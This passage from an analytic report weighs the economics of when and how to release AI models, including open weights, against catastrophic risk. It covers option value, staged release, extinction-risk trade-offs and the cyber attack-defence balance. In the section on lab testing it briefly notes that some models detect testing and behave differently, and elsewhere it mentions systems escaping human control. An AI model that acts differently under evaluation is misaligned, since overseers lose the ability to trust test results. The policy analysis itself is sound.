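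The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the expected loss, which is the probability that a disaster arrives this year and leaves the sector stuck with the new technology, multiplied by the loss if that happens. That loss is the old technology's output, which is gone for good, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

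Each year that passes without a disaster makes one less likely. In the main example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. After twenty years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%. The new technology's advantage over the old one has also grown by then, so more sectors switch to it, beginning with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up.

Surprisingly, the planner may want slower adoption when the new technology improves faster. Damage is proportional to QN, on the assumption that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at £1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year costs about £71 in today's money. If it grows by 3.8% a year, it costs £500. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.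 In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6% and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8%.

These dates depend heavily on the discount rate. At Acemoglu and Lensman's rate of 4%, a sector where the yearly damage would be twice what the new technology produces switches under their condition after about 29 years with slower growth and 37 years with faster growth. At 6%, it switches after about 20 years with slower growth and 12 with faster growth, which reverses the surprising result that faster growth delays the switch. Faster growth makes a disaster worse but also makes the new technology worth having sooner, and for this sector the second effect is stronger at the higher discount rate.

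The result also requires the damage to be large, meaning that δ is greater than α. In that case, the new technology does more harm after a disaster than its output is worth, and society would abandon it if it could. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason for more adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when nobody knows how large the damage would be, even a small chance of large damage justifies a longer delay. They also accept that faster adoption can be better if regulation can prevent misuse.

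In this model, unregulated firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order, with the sector that ought to wait longest going first. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

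The model is about using a technology and does not mention weights. A school can become dependent on a closed chatbot, and a company can stop using an open-weight AI system tomorrow, though it can't stop anyone else from using it. The irreversibility in the model may be much the same for open and closed weights when harm comes from dependence, but it is greater for open weights when harm comes from deliberate misuse, because the people doing the harm don't want to switch back.

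### Harms that people discover only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and argue that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the assumption is wrong for many harms. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing.

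Testing a product in a laboratory works well when the product behaves in use much as it does in tests, as medicines and building materials do. It is less useful when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but over a longer period it may also give them new and more personal ways to learn. Researchers can observe a chatbot's direct effect on a student's essay in a laboratory, but not what happens once schools, teachers and employers have adjusted to it.

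If a harm can be discovered only through use, we learn nothing about it by pausing. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, states that "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms".

Gans's model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b and possibly a damage d, both proportional to x, the share of full adoption. The prior probability of damage is µ, and δ is now the discount factor, the weight given to the second period relative to the first. If the technology is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals x, rising from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption.

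When adoption is reversible, adopting fully at once is worth b − µd in the first period and δ(1 − µ)b in the second, because people continue only if the technology proves harmless. The sum is positive if µ, the chance of harm, is below (1+δ)b/(d+δb). With the earlier figures (b = 10, d = 40 and no discounting, so δ = 1), the threshold is 40%. At a 30% chance of harm, for example, society expects to lose 2 in the first period but gain 7 in the second. Without learning, it should not adopt if the chance of harm is above 25%, so the prospect of learning can justify adopting a technology despite an expected loss in the first period.

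The January 2024 draft gives the denominator of this threshold as d − δb, which would raise the threshold to 67%. That does not follow from the draft's payoffs, because at a 50% chance of harm, society would expect to lose 10 in the first period and gain only 5 in the second.

When adoption is irreversible, the expected value is

(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x)

as long as people would go on to full adoption if they noticed no harm. The last term is the value of learning. It is zero if nobody adopts, because then nobody learns anything, and zero if everybody adopts, because then there is nothing left to decide. The best share lies in between, at

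x = [b − µd + δµ(d − b)] / [2δµ(d − b)]

With the example's figures, this share is two thirds and is worth about 4.67, compared with 4 for full adoption and 2 for waiting. Here too the draft prints a different numerator, which gives a share of 83%, worth only 4.5 under the draft's own payoffs. These slips change the numbers but not the direction of the argument. The version Gans (2025) published in *Economic Policy* keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption, especially if adoption may be reversible.

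The table gives the value of each choice in the example, depending on how people could find out about the harm.

| Choice in the first year | Tests reveal the harm | Only use reveals the harm | Nothing reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Full release, irreversible | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two-thirds release, irreversible | 5.33 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| Full release, reversible | 10 | 10 | 4 |

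Waiting is better than an irreversible release only in the first column. In the second column, the best irreversible choice is a partial release. An optimist, who would otherwise adopt fully, should hold some adoption back, and a mild pessimist, who would otherwise adopt nothing, should try the technology on a limited scale. In the example, such a trial remains worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches about 29%.

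Gans's argument works for harms that a society can notice, survive and correct. If people discover that a model can help someone make a pandemic only when one occurs, learning by doing has failed. Tests before release are also most informative for harms of this kind, since experts can check whether a model gives correct help with a dangerous procedure without anyone carrying it out. No similar test could measure the model's effect on teenagers' friendships. Waiting therefore tends to be valuable for the severe misuse that worries Bostrom and Amodei (the first column), but not for many social harms (the second column).

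Gans leaves out the danger of concentrated economic and political power because he is not sure that either kind of learning can guide policy on it. He thinks changing society's institutions is more likely to help than studying the technology further.

Preparing for a harm can also make learning about it less important. If better defences cut the damage in the example from 40 to 20 a year, immediate irreversible release becomes worth 12 over the two years, while waiting for a perfect test is still worth 8. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend is therefore partly a substitute for delay, provided that the defences are ready before the release.

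### What staged release can teach

A developer can learn cautiously by starting with a release it can take back. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who can give a product to a limited group in the first period and decide about general release in the second. In the model, each additional user reveals less than the one before. Under one setting, if a million users would be certain to reveal a harm, 10,000 would have a 10% chance of revealing it and 250,000 would have a 50% chance.

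An unregulated developer will not make the best choice about such trials, because it does not bear all the harm to others and may be too optimistic about its own product. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, taxing the harm would not solve this, since the regulator can't observe what the developer believes about the risks. They propose that the regulator either allow release or require a limited trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw the product. More than 50 financial regulators already run trials of this sort. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that people often found it implausible that an AI company would restrict its own product to learn about risks to society, but Anthropic did so with Mythos in April 2026.

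Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the only way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". This is close to Gans's view when the product is closed, because the company can change or withdraw it after release.

With open weights, the trial has to come before publication. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that the company did this with its model GLM-5.3. Citing the danger of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then offered broader access through its own service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

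During a closed stage, a developer can learn what people use the model for, which mistakes it makes in ordinary work, and which kinds of abuse people try. Some social effects, such as students handing in generated essays, will also appear, because they don't depend on who holds the weights. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers should keep watching abuse of comparable closed services even after publishing a model, as an indirect sign of what people may be doing with the downloaded copies.

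A good record as a closed model is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish, because a closed trial tests the model together with its safeguards, which anyone can remove once the weights are public. Suppose a thousand people ask a closed model for help with a crime and its filters stop 990 of them. The developer has learned that at least a thousand people wanted this help, but not how many would have succeeded without the filters. The most careful criminals may not have tried, since they know the company can read their requests. The trial also can't include the modified versions and tools that other people will build later.

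The developer has to learn about these dangers in the lab. According to Tse and colleagues, ordinary tests, in which someone questions the finished model, set only a lower bound on the worst it could do. Testers with full access to the weights can get a better estimate by fine-tuning or editing a copy, but the result still depends on their skill, their budget and the methods available at the time. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

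After publishing the weights, a developer learns less from use than Gans's model assumes, because it can't observe what people do with their copies. If outsiders find flaws in the weights, that knowledge will help with the next release, but it comes too late to change the decision about this one.

In Gans's irreversible case, the best choice was to release the technology to two thirds of the economy, and Hanemann had already noted that some results about option value change when a partial step is possible. That kind of partial release is difficult with model weights, because a fragment of the file won't run and a complete copy given to some people can reach everyone else. A developer could let only approved users download the model, as Tse and colleagues suggest. If each user has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 18% with twenty users and over 99.99% with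 a thousand. So limiting downloads to a small group can work, at least for a while, but giving the model to a large group only delays its public release.

For a single model, then, the choice is close to all or nothing, and the developer loses the middle option that was best in the second column of the table. It can still proceed gradually by publishing a weaker model and watching what happens before publishing a stronger one. This works if the stronger model's dangers are larger versions of the weaker one's, but not if they are of a new kind, because experience with a model that can't plan a cyberattack reveals little about one that can.

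A closed stage also reduces the loss from waiting. In the example, waiting meant that nobody used the model for a year. If a closed service provides 8 of the 10 units of benefit during that year, delaying publication of a safe model loses 2 units instead of 10. Giving some of the people who need the weights early access to them could reduce the loss further.

### The permanent costs of delay

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that precaution isn't automatically safe, because the harms it causes can be irreversible too. If a patient dies this year for lack of a medicine, approving it next year doesn't help them. The OECD similarly points out that when a government policy requires people to invest in equipment with only one use, they can't recover the cost if the policy turns out to be a mistake.

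The option value calculation already counts one permanent loss from waiting, the benefits of the first year, and waiting for a perfect test is still better than publishing at once. But it leaves out the possibility that a delay may close off later choices. A temporary restriction may become permanent because officials fear the blame for lifting it, or because companies that profit from it lobby to keep it. If there is a 50% chance that the restriction becomes permanent, waiting for a perfect test is worth only 4, the same as publishing at once. Businesses may also build their systems around a closed supplier during the delay and find it too expensive to leave.

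Delay may also prolong another danger that the technology would have reduced. For example, a natural pandemic could arrive while scientists wait for a model that would have helped them prepare. Ord's argument also applies here, because whether a year's delay loses a year of good life or only postpones it depends on what will end humanity's history.

Sunstein's objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks irreversibility settles the question in favour of waiting, but it gives no general reason to publish. If both choices can do permanent harm, we have to compare how large and how likely each harm is, and how hard it would be to repair. Losing a year of better crop advice is permanent for the farmers who needed it, but their country can recover. Neither choice is less harmful in every case, since delaying a cure for a common disease could kill more people than publishing a model that is only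 slightly useful to criminals.

### When rivals do not wait

The example so far has only one developer. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a rival will publish an equivalent model immediately, whatever the first developer does. If the rival does publish, the world gets the 4 that comes with irreversible release. The average value of waiting for a perfect test therefore falls from 8 to 5. Waiting is still better than publishing, but the gain shrinks from 4 to 1.

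Waiting does worse if the rival publishes a year later and ignores the test results. People then lose a year of benefits and get the harmful model anyway, so the expected total is 2. A delay is useful only if the people who could publish the model would change their plans after learning that it is dangerous. The value of waiting therefore depends on how long rivals take to catch up and whether they would accept the same evidence.

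Developers may publish even when waiting would be better for the world, because a developer that waits loses customers to those that don't, while everybody shares the benefit of avoiding the harm. Countries also have little incentive to run careful trials, since they can learn from trials elsewhere. Gans notes that this usually leads to too little learning, though his own model has a single policymaker. With open weights, a country can't learn from a release elsewhere without being exposed to its risks, because a model published in one country is available in all the others.

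The prospect of other developers releasing similar models weakens the case for one company's delay more than the case for an agreed delay. If ten developers are about to publish something similar, an eleventh has little to gain by waiting. But a developer that is far ahead has more control over when the capability first becomes public, so a delay gives it more time to learn.

### Entrenched technologies and the control dilemma

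All these calculations assume that people can still act on what they learn. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why they often can't, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, so many people and organisations depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

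Social media is a recent example. In *The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, Gans observes that many people now worry it damages children's mental health, but there is no simple regulatory solution because the platforms are everywhere. His model allows for adoption that can't be reversed but does not explain where irreversibility comes from. Collingridge argues that it comes partly from use itself. If so, wide adoption teaches us the most about a technology but also makes it hardest to do anything about it.

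The design of a technology can also become entrenched. Gans cites nuclear power, where early choices reflected military needs more than safety or efficiency, and later designers had trouble moving away from those choices. He worries that AI research is concentrating on too few designs, so that if the main one proves harmful, there will be no alternative to switch to. He wants public funding for other designs even while one dominates the market.

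Small trials are a partial answer. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends running more of them while the damage can still be limited, and finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible. For example, a hospital could keep its old procedure running alongside an AI system for a year, or a school could insist on a contract it can end. Such precautions cost money and can't make the publication of weights reversible, but they move an adopter towards the bottom row of the table, where trying the technology is worth more than waiting.

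Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply the same concern to governments. They warn that if a state waits until the risks and benefits of AI are unmistakable before it starts building its ability to act, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". A state can start hiring experts and setting up a way to test models earlier, without committing itself to restricting anything.

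"Wait and see" can refer to opposite policies. It can mean that developers should hold back a model until they know more, or that governments should hold back rules while developers go on publishing. Option value favours delaying whichever step is harder to undo. A government can repeal a testing requirement, although interest groups may make that difficult, but nobody can recall published weights. That is a reason to test a possibly dangerous model before its release. It is a much weaker reason for a broad ban, which would hold back many harmless models and might last long after anyone had stopped learning from it.

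## How much risk of catastrophe faster progress is worth

The earlier example about waiting assumed a possible harm of 40 a year and a benefit of 10. If the harm is human extinction, choosing those numbers requires deciding how extinction compares with higher incomes or longer lives. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about AI because they would accept different risks of extinction for the same gain. A few economists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have tried to work out how much risk a given gain is worth, usually by asking how fast technology should advance.

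### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. Society chooses how many years' worth of growth to take from it. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the danger come at once, and the survivors keep the higher income for good. Another year of running the AI is worthwhile as long as

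δ × v ≤ g

Here g is the growth the AI adds, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption (what a person spends on goods and services). Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. So each percentage point of growth justifies at most a sixth of a percentage point of yearly extinction risk. An AI that adds 10 percentage points of growth is worth running at a yearly risk of 1%, where δ times v is 6%, but not at 2%, where it is 12%.

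The discount rate does not appear in this condition because the extra income lasts as long as humanity does. Someone who cares more about the future therefore has more to gain as well as more to lose.

If the risk is 1% a year, society should keep pursuing faster progress until v, the value of life relative to consumption, has risen to 10. v rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. v is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, counting today's consumption as 1, and it reaches 10 when people consume about 55 times as much as now. That takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%, and a society with these values should accept that risk.

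When γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It is 6 now, rises to 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never reaches 7. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once people consume 57% more than today. Society should run the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a 4% risk. With γ at 3, it should stop after 2.4 years and accept 2%. Jones says his yearly risks are "completely made up", so neither 33% nor 4% is an estimate. But the case does show that a modest change in an assumption about well-being can change the acceptable risk by a factor of eight.

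His second model discounts the future and has a single risk, which society takes when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

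Unlimited wealth justifies surprisingly little risk in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling. When γ is 2, well-being can rise only from 6 to 7. That gain would justify a one-in-seven risk if incomes otherwise stood still, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would take people towards the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%. If γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

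The value of longer lives has no such ceiling in his model. He supposes that AI might cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At his discount rate, this would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became any richer. The gain from better medicine and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI does for health. When he lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption (with γ at 2) falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay as they are, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. The rise is partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. But he also gets a high figure without this effect. If the same number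 of people are born each year and everyone lives twice as long, someone who simply adds up well-being should accept a 50% chance of extinction.

That figure comes from comparing AI with a world that never finds another way to lengthen life. Suppose instead that humanity has 10,000 years ahead of it and that, without AI, medicine would double lifespans in a century. Each year with today's population counts as 1, and each year with the doubled population counts as 2. Adopting AI now is then worth 20,000 if everyone survives, and doing without it is worth 19,900, so the acceptable risk is 0.5% instead of 50%. For anyone who counts the whole future, the acceptable risk depends heavily on whether AI is the only route to a benefit or just a faster one.

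Jones lists other things his model leaves out. Investment in safety might lower the risk, and it might be best to delay until it has. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to cover pauses. According to a correction added in August 2025, the original code missed some cases in which a pause is the best choice.

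### How faster growth could lower total risk

In Jones's model, stopping technological progress carries no risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from the premise that people already have technology that could destroy them, so stopping is dangerous too. In this paper's model, the yearly danger depends on the level of technology a society has reached. The total danger is the yearly danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels, so faster progress shortens the exposure at every level.

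In this model, faster progress lowers the total risk of catastrophe if the yearly risk falls towards zero quickly enough, because it brings safety sooner. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe eventually happens at any speed. A permanent halt makes catastrophe almost certain, because even a small yearly risk adds up if it continues for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

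Ord accepted a version of this argument on the condition that a dangerous period does end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more original contribution is a reason to expect that it will. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. In Jones's example with γ at 2, an average American would give up about 0.6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing a year of life. If consumption doubled, the figure would be about 1.3% of the larger amount. The yearly danger could therefore rise while societies are poor and inventive, then fall once they are rich enough to be careful. Expecting to be richer in the future would also make people more careful today, since they would have more to lose.

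The newest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". If growth is slower than that, raising it to that rate improves both prosperity and the chance of survival.

The result holds only if technology and protection speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective policies improve on a timetable that doesn't depend on technology. The yearly danger is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time in years. If technology grows as √(1 + t), the total danger over all time is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), or about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. Ord's model has the same weakness, because AI and the institutions that respond to it rarely advance together.

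The effect of speed on risk also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from creating it. An AI model that helps people make pathogens is a danger every year until defences catch up. Building a system that may escape human control is more like a single gamble. If the odds at each such step are fixed, going faster leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping would avoid the risk of later steps. Haste can also make the odds worse. A yearly risk of 0.5% adds up to about 14% over thirty years. Passing through the same stage in fifteen years halves the total to about 7% if the yearly risk stays the same, but raises it to about 20% if hurried developers triple the yearly risk to 1.5%.

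The optimism about safety spending assumes that decision-makers are sensible. When an early draft appeared in 2019, a commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that states may spend on dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Another objection, in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that risk from advanced AI may be about to rise to a very high peak. Spending more on safety could lower that peak without requiring a different growth rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed is itself dangerous.

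### Science that also helps attackers

The economist Matt Clancy, who oversaw funding for research on innovation policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that he at first thought it obvious that better science was worth having. Good Ventures' *Matt Clancy on whether science is good* quotes an example of his that shows why he began to doubt this. In it, reforms make science 10% faster, so that after ten years it is a year ahead. Cures arrive a year sooner. But if scientists would have invented in year ten a cheap genetic engineering tool that anyone could use with parts ordered online, the tool and the danger of engineered pandemics now arrive in year nine.

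In *Report on the desirability of science given new biotech*, Clancy weighs the benefits of science to health and income against the later harm from people abusing new biotechnology. In the full study, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), he finds that the returns to science are strongly positive if we set aside the possibility that it ends civilisation. If we include that possibility, the answer depends on how much we value the long-run future and whose forecasts of the danger we believe.

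Whether faster progress is worth the risk depends on both the added chance of catastrophe and the value of what we might lose. Suppose faster science brings gains worth one good year for humanity. If only the next fifty years count, the expected loss equals the gain when faster science adds a 2% chance of ending civilisation. If the next 10,000 years count equally, the break-even risk is 0.01%. A forecaster who puts the added risk at 0.1% should support faster science on the shorter view and oppose it on the longer one. Someone who puts it at 0.001% should support it on both.

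In Clancy's analysis, the historical benefits of science outweigh ordinary harms, even serious ones. The case for slowing down therefore depends on a small chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, which is the part of the calculation with the weakest evidence.

### Risking surgery

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is one of the main arguments for restraint, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that people now alive might have good reason to hurry toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such a system might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison.

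Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. He calculates that they could expect to live about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Launching it immediately rather than never would then lengthen the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

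Few people propose never building it, so the more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases the wait ends when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because after that the deaths during another year's delay would outweigh the reduction in risk. With a 3% discount rate, the wait ends at a risk of about 15%, because the extra centuries of life count for less.

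These thresholds are high partly because 2.5% of people die each year in the model, which follows from assuming a constant death rate and an average of 40 years of remaining life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Using 0.8% in the same formula lowers the stopping point from 19% to about 6%. The true death rate would rise as today's population aged, but someone who started with a 20% risk would still wait several years instead of eight months.

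Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once a capable system exists and researchers can study it. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching the capability quickly and then pausing, often for some months or a few years, before deploying it widely. If tests keep finding problems, they should wait longer. He adds that the best launch time differs between people. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch.

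In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this kind of acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where critics objected that the choice of whose interests to count had settled the answer in advance. One wrote that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Existing people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom replied that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who might exist in the far future. He had left the interests of future generations for later work, and said a complete judgement would have to include them.

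The critics are right that this omission greatly affects the paper's conclusion. But the paper is still useful to people who reject its premise, because it describes what living people would lose if progress were delayed for the sake of future generations.

### Disagreements about values and about facts

Even when the facts are fixed, the choice between launching a superintelligence now and waiting can depend on how much we value future lives. Suppose that launching now would save the 62 million people who would otherwise die in the next year, and that waiting the year would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the lower risk would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, fewer than the 62 million saved by launching, so we should launch. If we also count the 100 trillion future people from the asteroid example, it would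 save about 100 billion, so we should wait. Waiting is better if a future life counts for more than about one two-thousandth of a present one.

A high discount rate has much the same effect as leaving most future people out of the calculation. So does the view that creating more good lives has no value, though someone who holds it may still want humanity to survive because people alive today want that.

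A ceiling on well-being works differently, by limiting how much people can gain. Jones's most cautious results come from assuming that great wealth adds little to a life that is already comfortable. Bostrom applies only a mild version of this assumption to extra years of life. Someone who thought 1,400 more years would be only twice as good as 40 would lower Bostrom's threshold for acceptable risk from 97% to 50%.

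Counting future people raises the stakes, but whether it favours caution depends on how delay would change the risk. If a rival would launch the same system anyway, waiting a year may save no future people. If war or another technology adds 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk during that year and nothing else changes, future people have as strong an interest in haste as they had in delay.

The main factual disagreements are therefore about how much safer a delay would make AI and how dangerous the world is without AI. People also disagree about whether a benefit that AI could bring soon would arrive later in some other way. None of these models measures these things. Jones made up his risks for illustration, Bostrom tries a wide range, and Clancy's verdict changes with the forecasts he uses. Better evidence could narrow these disagreements, but it wouldn't settle how much a future life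 is worth.

### What wide access would change

All these models concern the pace of technology, not whether people should be able to download AI systems. Every gain and danger in Jones's calculation could come from a secret laboratory. To apply the models to access, we have to ask how much wide access would add to growth and to risk.

To estimate how publishing model weights affects growth, we have to compare the value of the new uses people find with any revenue the leading developers lose. We should count only the benefits beyond what cheap closed access would already provide.

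Wide access also changes who gains. With γ at 2, an extra $100 does four times as much good for someone who consumes half the American average as for someone at the average. In Jones's model, poorer people should also accept more risk. At a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should refuse the 10% growth, but someone who consumes half as much should accept it, because their v is only 2.5. The formula doesn't work for the world's poorest people, because it absurdly gives a year of life no value when consumption falls to about $5,700 a year. In Bostrom's example, a person who would never get the new medicine gains nothing from an early launch but could still be killed by it.

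Clancy's imagined tool is so dangerous because anybody can order the parts. If only licensed laboratories could use it, faster science would bring cures sooner with less danger. But wide access could also lower risk, by giving more people the means to defend themselves or by spreading the wealth that makes societies willing to pay for safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a society being able to protect itself as it gets richer. Some of that protection, such as detecting pandemics early, works no matter who has a model's weights. But the argument also relies partly on bans on dangerous technology, which are hard to enforce once the weights are public.

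Publication also conflicts with Bostrom's advice to pause late, because a developer can't pause the use of a model whose weights are public. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, and that lead will be shorter if rivals can build on a nearly equal open model. But he also warns that a general pause could last until ordinary computers can run dangerous systems, at which point nobody could control them. Holding back weights for too long could therefore also be dangerous if hardware keeps improving and defences don't.

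If publishing weights raised growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, a large effect for one policy, Jones's exchange rate suggests that the gain would justify at most one sixth of that in added yearly extinction risk, or about 1 in 6,000. Even this limit is generous, because it assumes that the extra income stays equally valuable forever, while people who are getting richer anyway would value it less and less. No one can measure a risk that small directly, so judging whether publication stays below the limit depends on estimating how much access helps attackers and defenders.

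## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

The July 2026 industry letter and Dario Amodei disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more when a capable model becomes widely available. The letter argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to detect and respond to threats. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more. Both could be right about different dangers, because stopping a computer network break-in is very different from stopping an epidemic.

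### The attack-defence balance

The attack-defence balance describes whether a rise in capability helps those who cause harm more than those who prevent it. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars compared how hard it is to take territory with how hard it is to hold it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extend it to other conflicts, including cyberattacks. One of their measures divides the defender's investment by the minimum an attacker would need to invest to reach a chosen level of success. Suppose a bank spends £1 million a year on security, and a gang needs £100,000 for an even chance of breaking in. The ratio is 10. If the bank doubles its spending and the gang now needs £400,000, the ratio falls to 5, so attack has become harder relative to defence.

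A decision about releasing a model should depend more on how the release would change this ratio than on what the ratio is now. Breaking into banks may be easy today but become harder after a release if banks benefit more from the model than gangs do.

People also use the term for several outcomes that can change independently, such as how often attacks happen, how much damage they do and how difficult they are. For example, AI might make small frauds rarer while making the worst attacks more damaging. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that an overall verdict is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push the balance towards defence wherever it now stands. This is sensible advice for funders of security research, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model still has to estimate which way the release would push the balance.

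### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the balance between attackers and defenders can shift even when both double their efforts. They used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both, growing investment by the two sides favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

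They explain this with a wall along a border. An army can go round a wall that covers only half the border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts built before the Second World War, did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German invasion took advantage of the gap.

Software has gaps too. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share q of them. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which average 100 × q × (1 − q). The last column of the table is for a computer whose owner installs only nine out of every ten fixes.

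| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the owner installs every fix | Usable flaws if the owner installs 90% of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 |

An AI model that helps everyone find flaws improves both sides' search, which moves them down the table. Attackers gain at first, because most of the flaws they find are new to defenders. Once defenders have found nearly all the flaws, better search helps attackers little. But an owner who skips one fix in ten always leaves at least ten usable flaws, however good the defenders' search becomes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the same point about organisations that lag behind in security. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is good news only for companies that invest in defence.

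Nobody knows which row of the table best describes the world's software. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its Mythos Preview model, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). So many would not have remained if defenders had already found nearly all of them, so the upper rows probably describe early 2026 better. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws, but a software company has the advantage of being able to search its own code before anyone else sees it.

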